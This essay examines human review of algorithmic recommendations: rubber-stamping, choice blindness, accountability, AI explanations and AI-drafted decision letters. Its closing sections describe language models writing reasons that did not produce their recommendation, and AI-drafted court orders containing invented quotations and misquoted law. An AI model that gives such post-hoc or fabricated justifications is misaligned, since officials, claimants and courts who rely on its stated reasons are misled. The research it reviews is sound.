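Reviewers cannot examine a file without time to read it. In the study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an AI's assessment about as much weight as their own initial one, and the AI's influence seemed to grow under time pressure. But longer reviews require more staff time. One official would take about nine weeks to review 1,000 claims at twenty minutes each, compared with less than a week at two minutes each.

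Extra time helps against rubber-stamping but does not prevent rationalisation. The reviewer who searched the rent claim for twenty minutes used that time to find a ground for refusing it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer missed fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones.

Reviewers also need to be able to override a recommendation without fighting for permission. If disagreeing is likely to get them into trouble with a manager, they have a motive to find reasons to agree. But overrides can also undermine a sound policy. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) considered an employment service that uses an algorithm to pursue a public goal, such as lower unemployment, and lets officials make the final decision about each job seeker. In a simulation, officials had a significant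 effect on the results even when they could change only a limited number of recommendations. If officials' values differ from the agency's, or nobody has told them what the policy is for, their overrides can defeat the policy. The paper recommends defining the official's role clearly and explaining the system's aims.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two officials, Asha and Ben, each review all 1,000, override 50, and write full reasons in every file.

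| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that remain | 100 − 45 + 5 = 60 | 100 − 5 + 45 = 140 |

Asha removes 40 errors and Ben adds 40, so the agency would do better with no review than with Ben's. A manager who compared their override rates would see no difference, and neither would someone who read their files, because Ben's reasons are as detailed as Asha's.

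Audits of decision patterns can reveal other problems. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, and an auditor may notice that the same weak ground leads to refusal only in flagged claims. Checking a sample of agreements can catch rubber-stamping, but it would not easily distinguish Asha from Ben. Of the 950 recommendations that each accepted, 55 of Asha's and 95 of Ben's were wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about six errors for her and ten for him, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor would learn more by investigating their overrides afresh, since 45 of Asha's 50 were correct and only 5 of Ben's, but this requires evidence that settles what the right answer was.

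Test cases with known answers are a more direct method. If the agency gave Asha and Ben 20 files each with wrong recommendations, Asha would catch about nine and Ben about one. With a pass mark of five, Asha would fail about one time in fifty, and Ben would pass about three times in a thousand. The test would also need some files with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by overriding everything.

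Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, proposed a version of this for everyday work, which they compare to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. An organisation secretly puts mistakes into the AI's advice, sees whether staff notice, and then corrects any harm and discusses the results with them. People who keep missing mistakes receive warnings first and training later. The mistakes have to be serious enough to matter without being obvious. The paper illustrates the idea with a hypothetical medical case, so we don't know how well the drills work in practice.

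A drill that plants errors in live work is realistic, but an error could reach a claimant. If an organisation cannot be sure of stopping the drill in time, Hunter and colleagues favour a separate test environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice or turn to unmonitored AI tools. A benefits agency could avoid most of the risk to claimants by testing reviewers on closed claims where later evidence settled the answer, though reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

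Asha's good result would show that she catches errors, but not that the reasons she gives are the ones that led to her decisions. To test this, the agency could give the same rent claim to two groups of similar reviewers and show the flag to only one. If 10 in 100 refuse over the address without the flag and 50 in 100 do so with it, the flag accounts for about 40 of the 50 refusals. Nobody could say which 40, but the agency would know that letters mentioning only the address were often incomplete.

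### Testing reviewers before adopting a system

Green accepts that better procedures, including having reviewers judge the case first, may improve review, but doubts that they can fix it fully. Checking an algorithm's prediction can be harder than making one's own, particularly when the agency adopted the algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff. Policies also require consistency from the algorithm and flexibility from the reviewer without specifying which should prevail. Even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust system acceptable, because they would only make it run more accurately.

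Green would therefore move the main check from the individual reviewer to the agency. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report justifying that use. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide without it. Routine decisions with a reliable algorithm could be mostly automatic.

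If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show by experiment that the combination improves decisions and that people can do the checking expected of them. Green suggests starting with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then testing the officials who would use the system. Fogliato and colleagues point out why testing the officials matters: experts have established habits and may respond to AI differently from lay people. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, since officials' behaviour can change.

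The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to them.

Like the procedural view, this proposal treats the quality of review as something to find out by experiment, but Green assumes that review does not work until the agency has shown otherwise. That seems the better starting point, because the results on judging first have been mixed and someone like Ben could easily pass for a careful reviewer. The drawback is delay, which also harms people if the algorithm would have improved decisions. The experiments would have to examine reviewers' reasons as well as their results, or an agency could prove that its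 reviewers catch errors and still send out misleading letters.

None of the policies in Green's 2022 survey required an agency to test people with the algorithm before using it, and no public body seems to have published a test of its own reviewers using recommendations it knew were wrong. The American child-protection trials came closest, but they involved real families and no planted errors, and Allegheny County's wrong scores were accidental. Academics, rather than an agency, ran the Dutch experiment with civil servants.

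Recent guidance has not filled the gap. The London Office of Technology and Innovation's *Humans in the Lead* introduces a 2026 legal guide for London councils, which the office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths. It calls for competent, timely and meaningful human review, and tells councils to plan impact assessments, monitoring and appeals before they deploy a system. It does not mention testing whether reviewers can catch a wrong recommendation.

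## Do people invent reasons for choices they did not make?

The worry about rationalisation rests on the claim that people can sincerely explain a choice by citing something that had little to do with it. Psychologists have tested this claim for decades, mostly on students, passers-by and paid volunteers. Some recent experiments use AI advice or summaries, and one of them tested doctors.

### What people said had moved them

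Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier research and reported several small studies of their own. In most of their studies, they changed one thing about a situation for some people, checked whether the change altered their behaviour, and then asked them about it.

In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

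In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did quick tasks, such as naming a detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box.

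The closest parallel to reviewing a flagged benefit claim is an experiment about a college teacher with a European accent. Half the students watched a film in which he answered questions warmly, and half watched one in which he answered coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the teacher had affected their view of his accent, and thought the accent had made them like him less. A reviewer could reverse cause and effect in the same way. The flag could make her suspicious enough to see a missing flat number as serious, and she could then remember the missing number as the cause of her suspicion.

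People can also overlook a cause they have just seen. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for them to reach both at once. After several minutes Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. Some had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. Everyone in this group credited the twirling rather than the swinging cord.

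Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by looking back at how they made it. Their explanations therefore tend to be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. This also leads them to name causes that had no effect. In one experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside the room. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered them.

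This theory gives some reason for optimism about reviewers. An official may correctly name a risk score as a reason for her decision, because the score is far more noticeable than the position of some stockings and she knows that it could affect a decision. But if she believes that officials like her base their decisions on the documents, she will probably name a document instead.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson admitted. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence was often only part of the cause. About half of the students who gave an expected answer such as "Tide" would have given it without the word pairs, and the brand's fame may also have contributed to the other half of the answers. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the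 mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. One critic's reanalysis of a related study showed that people had some knowledge of what had influenced them. The research shows that people can miss real influences on their choices, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

### Defending a choice they had not made

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show that a group's explanations were wrong, but not that a particular person's was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

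People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time, and no more than 26 per cent including those they reported later. They gave reasons for the swapped photographs with as much detail and confidence as for the photographs they had chosen. Some praised features that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so those features could not have been why they made the original choice. Others described the woman they had actually chosen, for example mentioning a smile when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

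Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the swap with jam and tea. Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Some people also give reasons for moral opinions they did not express. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park how far they agreed with 12 moral principles or statements about current controversies. The researchers then used a lightly glued slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale, for example, now appeared to agree that it should be permitted to. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion,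 and 53 per cent of all participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said.

People with stronger opinions corrected the answers more often. But even among answers at the ends of the scale, people missed 31 per cent of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than others.

The effect on people's real political views is less clear. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although earlier Swedish research had found one. People were less confident about altered answers than about their own, even when they did not notice the alteration, so they seem to have kept some trace of their original view. In *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about survey answers made people see themselves as more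 open to competing candidates, at least briefly.

### Noticing and saying nothing

A participant who notices a swap may be too polite or puzzled to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* and found that participants often noticed the swap without mentioning it.

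They ran the procedure on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pictures. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, people mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time and later identified 83 per cent of the rest. Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when a wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

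The results of such experiments depend heavily on what the researchers swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), people noticed about twice as many swaps between neutral faces as between sad ones. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), people corrected most of the altered questionnaire answers, usually because they thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

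| Experiment | What the researchers altered | People | Alterations noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces on cards | 120 | 13% at the time, up to 26% in all |
| Hall and colleagues | Moral opinions on paper | 160 | 47% |
| *Self-delivered misinformation* | Questionnaire answers | 54 | 61% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Neutral faces | 60 | 34% |
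| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Colour photographs on a screen | 41 | 56% at the time, 92% in all |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a screen | 23 | 60% at the time, 72% in all |

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. The estimate is less reliable for faces, because more than a third of the faces people later identified as swapped were ones they had actually chosen. On a computer, people can also easily explain a wrong picture, for example by assuming they pressed the wrong key, whereas in a card trick they receive what looks like the photograph they chose.

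This criticism makes sincere invention look less common than the 2005 experiment suggested, but it is only partly reassuring about officials. Ten participants in the first experiment never mentioned a swap, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Nearly all of the ten had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. An official might likewise give reasons for a recommendation because the form seems to require them. She would know that her stated reason was untrue and could admit this in a confidential interview, whereas a reviewer who believed her own explanation could not.

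### Explaining AI answers and misjudging AI influence

Choice blindness also appears when people judge text written by AI. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people recruited online to choose the better of two AI answers in each of 20 comparisons, as workers do when they help train chatbots. In four of the comparisons, Wu then presented the rejected answer on the next screen as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 9 per cent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

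When asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next screen showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Other justifications still drew on the answer the person had actually chosen, and some were too vague to match to either answer. The objection about silence applies here too, since 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

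Wu's participants were defending a choice between two texts, whereas a reviewer has to decide how to use a machine's output alongside other evidence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *First Impressions*. They showed 278 people four products, including a camera and a dog leash. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each stage, so the researchers could measure how much each source changed their ratings. At the end, participants ranked the sources by helpfulness.

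People's rankings matched the measured influence in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28 per cent, they ranked the customer reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5 per cent. One participant wrote that they listen to people over AI.

This analysis was exploratory, and "helpful" doesn't mean quite the same thing as "influential". A shopper might reasonably find the reviews more helpful even though the summary came first and changed her rating more. But if people who distrust AI tend to overlook its effect on them, an official's scepticism about an algorithm is weak evidence that it didn't influence her.

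People may also misremember how they generally use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's accounts of their chatbot use with their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. Letting the chatbot make a decision came third in their accounts but first in the records. They overestimated how often they used it to think a question through. These findings concern memory for habits, so they cannot show whether anyone gave a false reason for a particular decision.

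Asking people how much they trust an AI is also a poor way to measure its effect on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites reviews that warn against this, and separately measures participants' opinions of the AI, whether they recognised its influence and how their decisions changed. Researchers can then detect a change in decisions even when opinions of the AI stay the same.

AI systems that explain their recommendations create another difficulty, because they give the reviewer reasons as well as a conclusion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that an AI's reasoned justifications can shape people's moral judgements by making the AI seem unbiased and "ethically literate". A reviewer persuaded by such a justification may honestly give it as her own. It would be the actual reason for her decision, but it would not be evidence that she reached that decision independently of the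 AI.

### Doctors with imperfect advice

In the experiment closest to professional review, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied 228 American critical-care doctors (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*). Each doctor read four to six difficult, invented cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. The doctors had AI advice for all but one case. Five sepsis experts had already scored every possible treatment, so the researchers could judge both the advice and the decisions.

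The AI's advice in these cases was often poor, and its single recommended treatment was the best choice only 32 per cent of the time. Doctors who saw that recommendation made the best choice 56 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for doctors without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, doctors who saw it often chose a slightly different treatment that was better.

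This is good evidence that experienced professionals can improve on a machine's suggestion. The advice still influenced them strongly. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for unaided doctors. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Seven doctors also wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reconsider the case, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Anything important that a doctor found on this second look could be a true reason for the treatment, as with the Colorado teams that asked about custody. The study did not test whether the doctors could give accurate clinical reasons for their choices.

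### How officials differ from people in experiments

Unlike someone in a choice-blindness experiment, a reviewer who rationalises did make the choice she is explaining. She is wrong only about why she refused the claim, and she would probably notice if a computer changed her refusal into a payment. Choice blindness therefore shows mainly that people can produce convincing reasons on demand, while the experiments with stockings and the teacher are closer to her mistake.

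Expertise should help an official recognise a bad recommendation, as it seems to have helped the doctors. In the Swedish survey, politically active people were better at noticing reversals of statements about current issues than reversals of abstract principles. But expertise may also make rationalising easier. If people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, an official who has handled thousands of claims has more plausible explanations to draw on than a passer-by has for choosing stockings.

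Officials' decisions also have serious consequences, whereas participants in the photograph experiments had little reason to care which face they had picked. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance of winning a €50 voucher, but this did not make them report more swaps. They cite other studies in which people noticed alterations more often when they cared about the subject. A reviewer may care a lot about getting a claim right, but a wrong decision mostly harms the claimant.

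Unlike the people in the card trick, a reviewer can go back to the evidence. The tenancy agreement and bank statement are still in the file, and she can check whether the missing flat number matters. This helps if she looks for evidence on both sides, but if she looks only for evidence that supports the decision, a thicker file gives her more of it.

Repetition could help reviewers notice an algorithm's errors, but it could also change their own standards. Participants in the computer experiments reported more swaps as the trials went on, probably because they became surer that something was wrong. A reviewer who learns how her cases turned out could similarly discover when the algorithm tends to fail. But an invented reason might also become a real one. Wu cites research in which people who had been given a face they had not chosen preferred it in later choices, although Grassi and colleagues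 note that other studies found no such change. A reviewer who has refused fifty flagged claims, citing mismatched addresses, may come to treat a mismatch as serious and begin to refuse unflagged claims for the same reason. Her explanations would then be true, but the algorithm would have changed her standards.

The most important difference may be that a reviewer knows a machine has made a recommendation, whereas the shoppers had no idea that position could affect their choice of stockings. Officials can see the score and discuss it, as the Douglas County teams did, so many of them should be able to say that it influenced them. Their willingness to say so may depend on whether the agency accepts the score as a legitimate reason. If managers expect every refusal to be based on a document, a reviewer has a reason to leave the score out of her letter and perhaps to forget that it mattered.

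### What a decisive study would need

To find out how often officials rationalise, researchers would have to vary the recommendation at random. They could use closed claims with known answers. Some reviewers would see the rent claim with a score of 87, some with a score of 20, and the rest with no score. If those who saw 87 called the missing flat number a serious discrepancy and those who saw 20 called it trivial, researchers would know that the score had affected how reviewers read the evidence as well as what they decided.

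They would also need to record the reasoning as it happened. Software could log when a reviewer opened each document, and she could take notes or speak her thoughts aloud. Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave wrong explanations within minutes or seconds of acting, so an interview at the end of the day would be too late. Speaking aloud might change how people decide, so some reviewers should work in silence for comparison.

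Each reviewer would then write the usual letter and say, in confidence, whether the score had made a difference. Suppose the score, like the flag in the earlier example, accounts for about 40 of 50 refusals. If only 15 of the 50 reviewers say it made a difference, at least 25 of those 40 refusals came from reviewers who did not recognise its effect or would not admit it. A follow-up question about why they had kept silent, like the one Grassi and colleagues asked, could help separate the two groups.

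Nisbett and Wilson made a similar calculation for their word pairs. For some answers, nobody reported an influence. For others, the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number the word pairs had probably influenced. So even if 40 reviewers said the score influenced them, they might not be the 40 it actually influenced. Researchers could check for this by including cases in which the score had no effect and counting how many reviewers still reported an influence.

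The known answers would also show whether the score improved the decisions, since a misleading letter can accompany a correct refusal.

Several experiments contain parts of this design. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio, received a recommendation from one of two AI models and could then revise their choice. One model recommended riskier investments, so the researchers could compare responses to different advice about the same products. Some participants also saw an explanation of the advice, which let the researchers separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. But a pension portfolio has no single right answer. Tao and colleagues planted known flaws and collected written reasons, but each student judged suggestions about their own writing, so the researchers could not compare two people's reasons for the same case.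 Sivaraman and colleagues had professional participants and answers scored by experts, but did not test whether the clinical reasons were true.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed their experiment with Dutch civil servants to find out whose advice officials followed. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full design with officials.

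## Does having to give reasons make reviewers more careful?

Many agencies require written reasons partly because they expect officials to think harder about decisions they must explain. A reviewer who has to tell a man why he cannot have help with his rent may look at his bank statement again, see that a missing flat number proves little, and pay him. But a reviewer who has to explain hundreds of refusals may instead learn which grounds satisfy managers and tribunals, and improve her letters without changing her decisions.

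Experiments in psychology have found that *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to someone else, can make people more careful or lead them to rationalise their decisions. Which effect occurs depends largely on when people make up their minds and what they know about the person they must answer to.

### Thinking before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants confidentiality. The others knew from the start that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded discussion. Some of those expecting a discussion knew whether the other person was liberal or conservative, while the rest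 knew nothing about that person's politics. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after marking their position on a scale.

Trained scorers then rated the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who thought some crimes deserve it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

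| Expected audience | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who expected to justify their views to a stranger considered more sides of an issue if they had not yet taken a position, and fewer if they had. Taking a position narrowed people's thinking only when they also had to defend it. Those who answered to nobody wrote equally complex thoughts whether or not they had taken a position. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people who have to account for something they cannot undo put most of their effort into finding reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong.

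Participants who knew their audience's politics tended to shift their own views towards the audience's. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, people with no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.48 and those expecting a conservative 4.36. This shift happened only when they wrote down their thoughts first, so they seem to have reasoned their way towards the other person's view rather than just pretending to share it.

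These results concern how people thought, not whether they were right. Even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2, so many of its members still wrote mainly about one side.

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this and many other experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who have already committed themselves to a position tend to defend it.

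Accountability also reduces errors caused by carelessness more than errors caused by ignorance. A reviewer who does not know what a score measures will not learn it by having to write a letter. Accountability can make some errors worse, because people tend towards the choice that is easiest to justify. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warned intelligence agencies that accountability is "no panacea".

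### A reviewer who sees the score first

An official who reviews rent claims knows before she opens a file that she will have to give reasons. But if the first thing she sees is the algorithm's score of 87, she may form an opinion before she reads any evidence. Having to give reasons could then make her more one-sided.

However, a score does not quite commit a reviewer to a decision. Participants in the 1989 experiment committed themselves by marking a form they expected a critic to see. A reviewer does something similar if the software makes her click "refuse" before she can enter her reasons. An agency could instead have her set out the evidence for and against the claim before she chooses an outcome. This would cost almost nothing and leave her free to change her mind while writing. It might do little for a reviewer who had privately decided as soon as she saw the flag, but the experiment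 did not test people in that position.

Who will read the reasons also matters. The experiment suggests that a reviewer will move towards the algorithm's view, perhaps sincerely, if the only person who checks her files is a manager known to trust the algorithm. A tribunal is closer to the ideal audience because she cannot be sure what it will think. But few claimants appeal against a payment, so she has to satisfy a tribunal mainly when she refuses a claim.

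Following the recommendation may also be the easiest choice to justify. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, observe that officials use algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. If the reviewer pays a flagged claim that turns out to be fraudulent, she will have to explain why she ignored a score of 87, but if she refuses an honest claim, she can cite both the score and the mismatched address.

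### Accountability for speed or accuracy

The most relevant experiments on accountability and automation come from simulated flying, where researchers can plant errors and count them. In *Automation*, Skitka described a study of 80 students who had to track a moving target, watch gauges and report their position. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

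The aid gave each student six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right most of the time.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used this kind of task to test whether accountability reduced such errors. They made some students accountable for their overall performance and others for one part of it, such as decision accuracy, speed or tracking. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer unannounced events. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

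A benefits agency that counts how many claims each official clears in a day, and checks that every file contains a well-written reason, is holding its reviewers accountable for their speed and their writing. The experiment gives no grounds for expecting either practice to reduce errors. For that, the agency would have to check whether the decisions were right, which is much harder with rent claims than with a simulated gauge. The students could also correct a wrong instruction by glancing at an instrument that never failed, whereas a reviewer has only documents that may be incomplete.

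The results for professional pilots were weaker. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier and colleagues, 1996) reported that both students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This may mean that accountability works only when people take it seriously. Another possibility is that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a new rule from management would not make careless pilots check more.

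Holding people accountable for relying on a machine may have a different effect. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers classified images with the help of AI recommendations. Some knew that others would see how much they relied on the AI, and they relied on it less. The researchers had to overrule 14 per cent of the recommendations the other workers had accepted to bring their reliance down to the same level. But a reviewer could rely on the AI less by overruling recommendations at random, which would not make her more careful. An official who is embarrassed about relying on a score could also keep relying on it and leave it out of her letter.

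None of these experiments asked officials to write reasons for real or realistic decisions about the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for more research on how such biases work inside government. The closest evidence on writing reasons is the experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which students who had to justify each choice accepted fewer flawed AI suggestions. It favours the view that giving reasons makes people think, but the students, unlike officials, had no manager to please.

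### When the system explains itself

Some systems explain their recommendations to the reviewer. An explanation could help her spot a mistake or give her a reason to copy into the file. Officials have taken part in more experiments on these explanations than on accountability.

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) based the test in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* on Dutch applications for asylum and residence permits. Participants decided cases on their own, with a system of written rules, or with a machine-learning system. The rule-based system showed how it had reached its suggestion, while the machine-learning system gave only a suggestion and a level of certainty. Both systems sometimes made wrong suggestions. Participants made more correct decisions with algorithms than without them. Explainable advice combined with experience helped them detect wrong suggestions, though even experienced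 participants missed some.

This is encouraging, but the two systems differed in more than their explanations. They reached their suggestions in different ways and could make different kinds of mistakes, some of which may have been easier to spot. The researchers also left out cases whose outcomes had been contested, where human review matters most, so that every case they used would have a correct answer.

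Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. The experiment had 124 participants, according to Selten's thesis, *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms*. Selten and colleagues point out that officers could correct a faulty system if their intuitions were sound, but that if their intuitions were biased, it would be hard for a fair system to correct them. Officers could still borrow wording for their reports from an explanation that matched their view.

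A later study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested explanations of crime predictions on retired police officers and members of the public. The explanations used text, pictures or both. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust in the system without improving their decisions, and no version helped people trust the system only when it deserved trust. This is a bad combination for a reviewer who rationalises, because she would feel surer of a recommendation without being any better at judging it.

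An agency could easily mistake such an effect for success. Suppose an algorithm makes 900 right recommendations and 100 wrong ones. Without explanations, reviewers reject 90 of the right ones and accept 60 of the wrong ones, so 150 decisions are wrong. With explanations, they trust the algorithm more, rejecting only 45 right recommendations but accepting 80 wrong ones. The total falls to 125, and the agency can truthfully say that explanations improved its decisions, even though reviewers fail to correct 20 more of the algorithm's mistakes.

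According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments showed that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, if the rent system explained that another department's records show a different tenant in the flat since March, the reviewer could telephone that department. If it said only that "address consistency" had raised the score, she would have nothing new to check, though she would know where to look for a ground for refusal.

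*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations improved people's decisions when they had to detect deception, where the explanations gave them information they could not easily work out. Explanations did little when people had to judge the sentiment of a text, which they could already do without help. The paper recommends first testing what people can do unaided and then choosing explanations that fill the gaps. For example, a benefits reviewer can see for herself that a flat number is missing, so a more useful explanation would include how often flagged claims with that mismatch turn out to be honest, which she cannot see.

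In a recent experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people recruited online decided whether to grant parole. They worked alone, with an AI's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a statement of how biased it was, and they decided more fairly with the statement. The researchers generated these statements at random. The result therefore shows that people respond to a warning about bias, but an agency would need a reliable way to measure the bias before it could give one.

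### Reasons drafted by a language model

A language model can go beyond explaining a score and write the whole letter. It generates text step by step to fit its instructions, the documents it has been given and what it has already written. If an official gives it the rent file and asks for a refusal, it will select material that supports a refusal and present the mismatch as a serious doubt about where the man lives. If she asks for an approval, it can describe the same mismatch as a common omission. Both letters may describe the documents accurately, but neither shows that the evidence determined the outcome.

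Asking the model to choose the outcome as well does not fully solve this problem. Its draft may give reasons that did not produce its recommendation, just as a letter written by a person may. The official who signs the draft could then adopt a rationalisation that the model wrote.

Public bodies already use language models for parts of this work. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) lists summarising documents and helping with decisions among the main uses in American public administration. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) considers the risks of officials prompting chatbots, including subtle bias and obvious mistakes.

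The clearest example of machine-drafted reasons is in Nevada. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the state employment department's plan to use a Google system in appeals about unemployment benefits. The system analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends that the department approve, deny or modify the claim. A *referee*, the official who decides the appeal, then reviews the draft. The department expected the time for a ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

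A referee who agrees with the draft signs it and issues the decision. If she disagrees, she has to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy. The department could learn from these investigations, but agreeing is clearly less trouble for the referee. Five minutes is also too short to read a long transcript, so a referee who kept to that time would often have to judge the draft by how convincing it sounded.

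Experts quoted in press reports warned that a false finding of fact in the draft might survive a further appeal, because a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own. Pasquale also mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders. The orders misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

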